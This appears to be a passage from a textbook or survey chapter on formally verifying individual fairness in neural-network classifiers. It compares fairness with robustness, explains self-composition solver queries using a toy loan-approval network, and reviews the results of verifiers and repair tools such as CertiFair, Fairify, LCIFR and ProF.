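*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) defines both fairness properties and requires the two people to differ in at least one protected attribute. With slack, a verifier could compare a woman of 40 with a man of 43 if the tolerance for age is five years. A proof of the version with slack also proves the version without it. *Fairify* also adds a targeted form that covers only part of the input range, such as people in sales with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week.

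Fairness, like robustness, can be defined at a single input. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, call a network individually fair for one person if changing that person's protected attributes never changes the decision. Checking this rarely needs a solver. For example, if the only protected attribute has two possible values, running the network twice is enough. If the other attributes may also vary slightly, a solver can check one small box for each value of the protected attribute, much as it checks a norm ball.

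### Robustness and fairness compared

In words, the properties are:

| Property | Inputs compared | Condition for equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| local robustness | one fixed input with all others | every attribute differs by at most ε |
| global robustness | all pairs | every attribute differs by at most ε |
| local fairness | one person with all others | only protected attributes differ |
| global fairness | all pairs | only protected attributes differ |
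| global fairness with slack | all pairs | the other attributes differ by at most their tolerances |

Robustness and individual fairness define similar inputs differently. A norm ball treats all attributes alike and allows each to change slightly, whereas individual fairness allows a protected attribute to change completely but keeps the others fixed or nearly fixed.

Most robustness proofs also concern chosen test images, while Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, aim to prove fairness for every similar pair in the domain. That domain is normally a box in which each attribute can take any value in its range, so it can include impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A counterexample with such a person disproves the formal property but is little evidence of how the classifier treats real applicants.

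The choice of metric also needs a different kind of justification. An engineer can defend a radius of 2/255 by showing that nobody notices the change, but whether two loan applicants are similar is a question of policy. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

### Why neither property implies the other

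Suppose the example network decides on loans, where A means "refuse" and B means "approve". Let x1 be a rescaled income and x2 a protected attribute with the values 0 and 1. For a person at (0.3, 0), the score of B is 0.6 and the network refuses the loan. In the ball of radius ε around this person, the score of B is at most 0.6 + 2ε, so the network is locally robust at every radius below 0.2. But for a person with the same income and the other value of the protected attribute, at (0.3, 1), h1 is 1.3 and the network approves the loan. The decision depends on the protected attribute for everyone whose x1 is between 0 and 0.5.

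Now suppose that x2 takes the values −1 and 1 instead. Changing its sign only swaps h1 and h2, so their sum stays the same and the network is perfectly fair, in that the protected attribute never affects its output. The network approves anyone whose x1 is above 0, but it is not robust near that threshold. The score of B is 0.99 at (−0.01, 1) and 1.01 at (0.01, 1).

The robustness check misses the unfair case because the ball is too small to reach the other value of x2. A ball of radius 1 around (0.3, 0) would include (0.3, 1), so local robustness at that radius would imply local fairness for that person. If x2 were coded as −1 and 1, the radius would have to be 2. Whether a robustness proof implies anything about fairness can therefore depend on how a programmer coded the attribute.

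### When slack rules out every useful classifier

The chain argument doesn't apply to fairness without slack. If two people count as similar only when their incomes are exactly equal, everyone in a chain has the same income, so any rule that ignores the protected attributes is fair in this sense.

Slack in a continuous attribute brings the problem back. Suppose the tolerance for income is 100 dollars. A woman who earns 30,000 dollars must get the same decision as a man who earns 30,100, who must get the same decision as a woman who earns 30,200, and so on. Requiring each pair to differ in a protected attribute doesn't stop the chain, because it can alternate between men and women. If the property covers all incomes, the decision can't depend on income. The same goes for age in whole years with a tolerance of five. If every unprotected attribute has slack like this, the classifier must be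 constant.

The fair version of the example network approves everyone with x1 above 0, whatever their protected attribute, yet it still fails. With a tolerance of 0.1 for x1, a verifier can return the people (−0.05, −1) and (0.05, 1) as a counterexample, although the protected attribute did not affect either decision. Any cut-off on income fails in the same way.

The chain stops at attributes whose values are further apart than the tolerance, such as job categories. Athavale and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier fairness verifiers relied on these gaps, so a decision could not depend on continuous inputs alone. As with global robustness, one can fix this by requiring equal decisions only where the network is confident, letting it abstain, or comparing scores instead of decisions. A targeted property can also hold if its range contains no cut-off, and the local form avoids the problem for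 anyone far enough from a cut-off.

### Objections to individual fairness

A network can ignore a protected attribute and still discriminate through a proxy. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of zip codes, which can correlate strongly with ethnicity, and calls it too permissive to compare only people whose unprotected attributes are identical. Dwork and colleagues call such proxies redundant encodings. They cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer would not have hidden his preference.

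They reply that the metric can treat people as similar even if their proxies differ. In a verifier, this means giving the zip code an unlimited tolerance, as if it were protected too. This works only for known proxies, and it prevents the network from using any legitimate information those proxies contain. Zhang and Sun note that sensitive and other features are often hard to separate.

Ignoring the protected attribute can cause unfairness. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, the most talented students in a minority go into engineering, while those in the majority go into finance. An employer who looks for talent among finance students, without regard to group, will pick the wrong members of the minority. A good metric could treat a minority engineering student as similar to a majority finance student, but the version of individual fairness that verifiers check doesn't allow this. It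 requires equal decisions for people with the same degree, whatever their group.

Another objection is that changing only one attribute may not describe any real person. Someone born with a different sex might also have had a different education and income. Counterfactual fairness therefore compares each person with who they would have been, according to a causal model, if the protected attribute had been different. John and colleagues describe the test that changes only the protected attribute as a simplified form of counterfactual fairness.

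The two tests can disagree. With x2 coded as 0 or 1, the example network refuses the person at (0.3, 0) and approves the one at (0.3, 1). Suppose a causal model says that the first person's income would have been −0.2 if x2 had been 1. At (−0.2, 1), the score of B is 0.8 and the network still refuses the loan, so under the causal model changing x2 does not change this person's decision. The simpler test needs no causal model because it answers a narrower question, whether the network uses the protected attribute when everything else on the form is the same. A causal model adds assumptions that people can dispute as much as any metric.

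The metric attracts the most criticism. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what it means for two people to be similar, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the answer depends on context. The guide also notes that the definition compares only similar people. The definition therefore does not limit how differently a classifier may treat two people whom the metric places far apart.

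Dwork and colleagues accept that obtaining the metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach, but they say lenders and universities already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades, and that publishing them would at least let people argue about them. They also suggest asking experts to judge a limited number of pairs and computing the other distances from those answers. The 2021 critique mentions a similar proposal that relies on a human arbiter. None of these proposals guarantees that a metric is correct, and someone who rejects the tolerances used in a fairness proof has no reason to accept its conclusion.

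### Why group fairness has a different form

Group fairness compares rates instead of pairs. One version, statistical parity, requires that two groups S and T have nearly equal chances of a given outcome:

|P(approved, for a random member of S) − P(approved, for a random member of T)| ≤ ε

These probabilities depend on the population as well as the network. One version of the example network approves everyone with x1 above 0, whether x2 is −1 or 1. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other have x1 above 0, the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, although the protected attribute never changes a decision. In a population where both shares are 45%, the same network satisfies parity exactly.

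Parity can also hold while individuals suffer discrimination. With x2 coded as 0 or 1, the network approves members of group 0 if x1 is above 0.5 and members of group 1 if x1 is above 0. If 40% of each group exceed their group's limit, the approval rates are equal, but a person at (0.3, 0) is refused a loan they would have got as a member of group 1. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this, in which a company meets its quota by choosing unqualified members of a minority to justify future discrimination. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls individual fairness more fine-grained than group notions for this kind of reason.

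Under the Lipschitz condition, the two kinds of fairness are compatible if the groups are similar enough. Suppose we match the members of S with the members of T so that matched people are 0.1 apart on average. The chances of approval within each pair differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' approval rates differ by at most 0.1. The smallest average distance over all matchings, called the earthmover distance, is therefore an upper limit on the gap in approval rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that some classifier satisfying the Lipschitz condition reaches this limit. If the groups are far apart, equal rates may require treating similar people differently. For this case, Dwork and colleagues propose relaxing the condition between the groups while keeping it within each group.

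No single pair of applicants can violate statistical parity, so a solver that searches for an unfair pair cannot check it. Verifiers for group fairness instead have to calculate probabilities over a model of the population. The same difference affects programs that monitor a classifier in use. Gupta and colleagues explain that a monitor for individual fairness has to store every past decision, since any of them could form an unfair pair with the next one, while a monitor for group fairness needs only a few summary statistics.

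## Checking fairness with solvers

Because individual fairness is a 2-safety property, solvers usually check it by self-composition. They take two copies of the network, give them inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, and search for a case where the decisions differ.

### Two copies of one network

Take the loan example again, with an income x1 between −1 and 1 and a protected attribute x2 of 0 or 1. Class B means "approve", and primes mark the second copy. The query asks for values that meet all of these constraints:

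- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and x1' = x1
- x2 = 0 and x2' = 1
- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h1' = ReLU(x1' + x2') and h2' = ReLU(x1' − x2')
- h1 + h2 ≤ 1 and h1' + h2' > 1

In the last line, the first copy refuses the loan and the second approves it. A second query swaps the two decisions, and the network is fair only if neither query has a solution.

If x1 is between 0 and 1, all four ReLUs are stable. B scores 2x1 in the first copy, where both ReLUs are on, and x1 + 1 in the second, where only h1' is on. The last line becomes 2x1 ≤ 1 and x1 + 1 > 1, so every x1 above 0 and up to 0.5 gives a violating pair. If x1 is 0 or less, B never scores more than 1 in either copy, so both copies refuse. The swapped query has no solution, because x1 would have to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.

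Replacing x1' = x1 with |x1' − x1| ≤ ε allows the two incomes to differ by up to ε. A protected attribute with more values needs more pairwise comparisons, for example ten for five values.

The 2022 system CertiFair combines the two copies into one ordinary network. Khedr and Shoukry place each layer's weight matrix twice along the diagonal of a larger matrix and fill the rest with zeros, so neither copy affects the other. A final layer computes the absolute difference between the two decisions, using |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The property holds if this output is always 0. Using one network helps because many tools accept only one network input, as Biswas and Rajan found when they tried to run fairness queries on existing robustness verifiers. VNN-LIB had the same limitation before version 2.0.

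### Why fairness is harder to check than local robustness

A fairness query covers the whole input range instead of a small ball, so more ReLUs are unstable, and each ReLU appears twice because the query uses two copies of the network. Biswas and Rajan gave the plain two-copy query to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, for 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. With 30 hours per network, Z3 settled the query for one of the 25.

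Bounding the two copies separately works as badly here as for global robustness. In the fair version of the example network, where x2 is −1 or 1, B scores x1 + 1 in both copies. Interval arithmetic limits each score to between 0 and 2, so it cannot rule out one copy approving and the other refusing. A linear program that keeps the equation x1' = x1 can rule this out, because x1 + 1 cannot be both above 1 and at most 1.

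In terms of computational complexity, however, checking fairness is no harder than checking robustness. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking fairness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, using two copies of the network whose inputs are related by linear equations. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, as it is for local robustness. The on/off patterns of the ReLUs in both copies again serve as a certificate.

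### Turning fairness into local robustness

One way to avoid the two-copy query is to check one person at a time. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, split the network into an encoder, which converts a person's attributes into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which decides from that list. Their system, LCIFR, works as follows:

1. Train the encoder to give similar people nearly identical lists.
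2. For one person, use integer programming to find the largest L∞ distance ε between their list and the list of anyone similar.
3. Use integer programming again to prove that the classifier is locally robust at radius ε around that person's list.

If the last step succeeds, everyone similar to that person gets the same decision. The organisation that trains the classifier needs only the lists and the distances, not the original attributes or the definition of who counts as similar, but it has to trust whoever built the encoder.

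The method can fail on a fair network because the ball contains lists that no person has. Treat the two ReLUs of the example network as the encoder, and let x2 be −1 or 1. The person at (−0.5, 1) has the list (0.5, 0), and the matching person at (−0.5, −1) has (0, 0.5). Both score 0.5, so the network refuses both. The distance between the lists is 0.5, but the ball of that radius around (0.5, 0) also contains (1, 0.5), which scores 1.5, so LCIFR could not certify this person. The training in step 1 is meant to make such balls smaller.

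Ruoss and colleagues tested LCIFR on several standard datasets. The task for Adult is to predict from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For German credit it is to rate loan applicants, for COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and for Law School to predict whether a student will pass the bar exam. The table gives results, in percent, for a definition of similarity that ignores certain categories and allows small differences in numerical attributes.

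| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary encoder | Accuracy, LCIFR | People certified, ordinary encoder | People certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3 | 81.3 | 47.5 | 97.6 |
| German credit | 76.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 95.5 |
| COMPAS | 65.6 | 63.7 | 30.9 | 75.6 |
| Law School | 84.4 | 84.5 | 11.6 | 28.9 |

Certificates took an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds each, depending on the dataset. The networks were tiny, with at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons in the encoder and a logistic regression as the classifier.

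Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to images in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*. They used a generative model to describe which images show similar people, and randomised smoothing to prove that the encoder maps those images close together. They then completed the certificate by proving that the classifier is locally robust.

### Verifiers for the whole input range, 2020 to 2024

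LCIFR certifies fairness for one person at a time, so it provides no guarantee for a new applicant until someone runs it again. Other early methods tried to cover all possible applicants. Their results show what the first tools could do, and today's solvers may do better.

Fairness is easy to check for a linear model. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom x1 + 0.3x2 exceeds 0.5, where x2 is the protected attribute and equals 0 or 1. Changing x2 shifts the score by 0.3, so the model is unfair to everyone whose x1 is above 0.2 and at most 0.5. John and colleagues' 2020 verifier handles linear models and kernel classifiers, which replace the weighted sum with a curved function. It does not apply to neural networks, and Khedr and Shoukry describe it as sound but incomplete.

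Libra, which Urban and colleagues published in the same year, divides the input space and analyses each part forwards and backwards through the network to find regions where the protected attribute might affect the outcome. Biswas and Rajan point out that Libra cannot allow small differences in the other attributes and does not produce counterexamples. The five networks they took from work on Libra had 10 to 45 neurons.

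**CertiFair.** Khedr and Shoukry pass their combined network to PeregriNN, a complete verifier that starts from the triangle relaxation. They run a separate query for each combination of categories, such as occupation and marital status, and report the share of combinations with no counterexample. They also train networks to be fair by adding a penalty to the usual loss. The networks have two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons. These are the results, in percent, for fairness without slack:

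| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training | Certified share, ordinary training | Certified share, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55 | 82.33 | 1.77 | 97.86 |
| German credit | 75.30 | 72.66 | 14.81 | 92.59 |
| COMPAS | 68.30 | 65.08 | 47.22 | 100.00 |
| Law School | 87.60 | 84.90 | 34.16 | 70.10 |

The penalty is an upper bound on how much the output can differ between any two people, similar or not, so reducing it to zero would give everyone the same output. Khedr and Shoukry therefore also report how often each network gives a positive decision. When they allowed slack in the numerical attributes, this rate fell from 21.5% to 9.1% on the Law School dataset.

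With slack, the network trained on Adult reached a certified share of 100%. By the chain argument, if the numerical attributes vary continuously, such a network must give the same decision to everyone with the same categorical attributes. Its decisions can then depend on someone's occupation but not on their age or working hours. It still classified 82.34% of the test data correctly.

Checking only the people in a dataset can be misleading. In one experiment on the Adult dataset, the verifier found no unfair treatment around any of the data points, but it certified only 66% of the combinations.

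Biswas and Rajan's Fairify makes the two-copy query manageable by dividing the input range into boxes and simplifying the network separately in each one. In the example network, x2 is 0 or 1, so x1 − x2 is never positive in the box where x1 is at most 0. There h2 is always 0, and Fairify can delete it. The remaining term, ReLU(x1 + x2), is at most 1, so the network refuses everyone in the box and is fair there.

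If the solver still fails after 100 seconds, Fairify also deletes neurons that only seem inactive, based on 1,000 simulated inputs. The result then applies to the smaller network, but not necessarily to the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the smaller network instead and report no loss of accuracy.

Fairify was tested on 25 networks for Adult, German credit and Bank marketing (which predicts whether a customer will open a term deposit). Sixteen of them came from the data science site Kaggle. Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify showed that 19 were unfair. With an hour and smaller boxes, it showed that three of the other six were also unfair. It did not prove any of the 25 fair. The table shows four of the 30-minute runs.

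| Network | Neurons | Boxes | Unfair | Proved fair | Undecided or not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (BM6) | 35 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 |
| Bank marketing (BM4) | 318 | 510 | 1 | 30 | 479 |
| German credit (GC4) | 24 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 |
| Adult (AC1) | 45 | 16,000 | 8 | 15 | 15,977 |

A single unfair box proves the whole network unfair, but proving the network fair requires showing that every box is fair. The solver processed 29 boxes for the Adult network in half an hour. At that rate, all 16,000 would take more than eleven days, even if the solver never timed out.

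**Fairness with a confidence threshold.** Athavale and colleagues gave Marabou two copies of a network in 2024 and required equal decisions only where the network was confident. Marabou cannot handle softmax, so they approximated it in two steps. The confidence in the leading class depends on its lead over a smooth combination of the other scores:

ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k))

The log-sum-exp of the k other classes' scores lies between the highest of those scores and that score plus ln k. Using the upper limit gives a confidence that is never too high. With two classes there is only one other score, so this step is exact. With three, it can underestimate the confidence by up to 0.17, and a sound proof has to allow for this by checking a lower threshold. The method then replaces the remaining S-shaped curve with 35 straight segments.

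On a German credit network, Marabou proved fairness at a confidence threshold of 0.5 in 10 seconds for gender and 11 seconds for age. With two classes, this threshold excludes only ties, so these results are close to proofs of ordinary fairness. On COMPAS, with three classes and ethnicity as the protected attribute, Marabou took nearly three hours to prove fairness for confidence above 99.9%. One of its counterexamples had a true confidence of 96.9%, so the property is false at thresholds below 96.9%. The approximation leaves thresholds between 96.9% and 99.9% undecided.

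### What a certified share means

A figure such as "70% certified" depends on how the verifier divides the input range. In the example network with x2 equal to 0 or 1, the decision depends on the protected attribute for a quarter of the incomes between −1 and 1. If a verifier splits this range at 0 into two boxes, it can certify only the left one, or 50% of the range. With ten equal boxes, the violations fall in three of them, so it can certify 70%. Smaller boxes bring the certified share closer to 75%, but each extra box needs another query.

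The share also gives every box the same weight, however few people the box describes. One of Fairify's counterexamples for Adult was a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. A network with a high certified share could still be unfair in the few boxes that contain most applicants, and a network with a low share could treat nearly all real applicants fairly. LCIFR's percentages avoid this problem because they count people from a test set, but they are only estimates for people outside that set.

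FairQuant (Kim et al., 2025) is a more recent verifier for the whole input range. It bounds the network with symbolic intervals and refines the analysis where the bounds are too loose. Zhang and Sun note that such methods still leave part of the range undecided.

### Fair training since 2025

Zhang and Sun tried to avoid this problem in 2025 by starting with a network that is already fair. They gave it tiny random weights, proved the untrained network fair with Fairify, and then trained it with a method meant to keep it fair. The training program sometimes replaced a person's protected attribute with a different value chosen at random. They set the probability of replacement so that changes favouring one group should cancel out on average.

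Fairify proved all six untrained networks fair, in 2 to 38 minutes each. This was much easier than verifying trained networks, probably because an untrained network barely distinguishes between people. The untrained network for the census data was 75.4% accurate, about what it would get by predicting the lower income for everyone.

After training, changing the protected attribute never altered a decision on the test data. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 83.2% on the census data and from 72.5% to 67.8% on COMPAS. Training took about a quarter as long as with LCIFR. The method ran on a network with 8.4 million parameters, far more than any of the fairness verifiers above had handled.

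Zhang and Sun describe the trained networks as provably fair, but this claim is weaker than a solver's proof. They prove that an update preserves fairness in expectation, using averages and approximations for small steps. In a real training run, the changes need not cancel exactly. They bound the probability of a large deviation but do not report running a verifier on the trained networks, which would settle whether those networks are fair.

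### Using counterexamples for repair

A developer can learn from a counterexample which people the network treats differently, and from Fairify's boxes where such cases occur. The simplest response is to add the counterexample pairs to the training data and retrain, but this does not guarantee fair treatment, even for those pairs.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes ProF, a program that modifies a network to guarantee that each person in a chosen set gets the same decision as everyone in their group of similar people. ProF first adjusts the earlier layers to narrow the interval bounds on their outputs across each group. It then uses integer programming to find the smallest change to the last layer that guarantees the same decision within each group.

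The example network illustrates the second step. The people at (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 1) have the ReLU outputs (0.3, 0.3) and (1.3, 0), and the network approves only the second. Raising B's score by 0.4 would bring the first person up to the threshold. Reducing the weight of h1 from 1 to about 0.77 would bring the second person down to it. This is the smaller change, so the program would make it, and the network would then refuse both people. Individual fairness allows this because it requires only that the two decisions be equal, whether or not they are good.

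This repair also moves the unfair range instead of removing it. The network's decision now depends on x2 when x1 is between 0.3 and about 0.57, rather than between 0 and 0.5. It is now fair to someone at 0.2 but unfair to someone at 0.55, whom it used to approve regardless of x2.

Ma and colleagues used ProF to repair networks for nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with 100 people each time. It removed all unfair treatment of those 100 people in every case, in 18 seconds on average. The evidence for everyone else comes from tests on the full datasets, where the share of people whose decision depended on the protected attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43% on average, while accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points. The best earlier repair method reduced the share to 3.02%. The hardest case was age on COMPAS, where the share fell from 44.86% to 0.49% and accuracy from 73.85%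 to 70.28%.

If slack is not required, a much simpler repair is to give the network the same value of the protected attribute for everyone. With x2 always set to 0, the example network approves anyone whose x1 is above 0.5, and no solver is needed to see that it is fair in this sense. The network loses some accuracy and can still discriminate through proxies, but both are also true of the more elaborate methods. Neither Zhang and Sun nor Ma and colleagues compare their methods with this option, so it is unclear how much accuracy those methods save.
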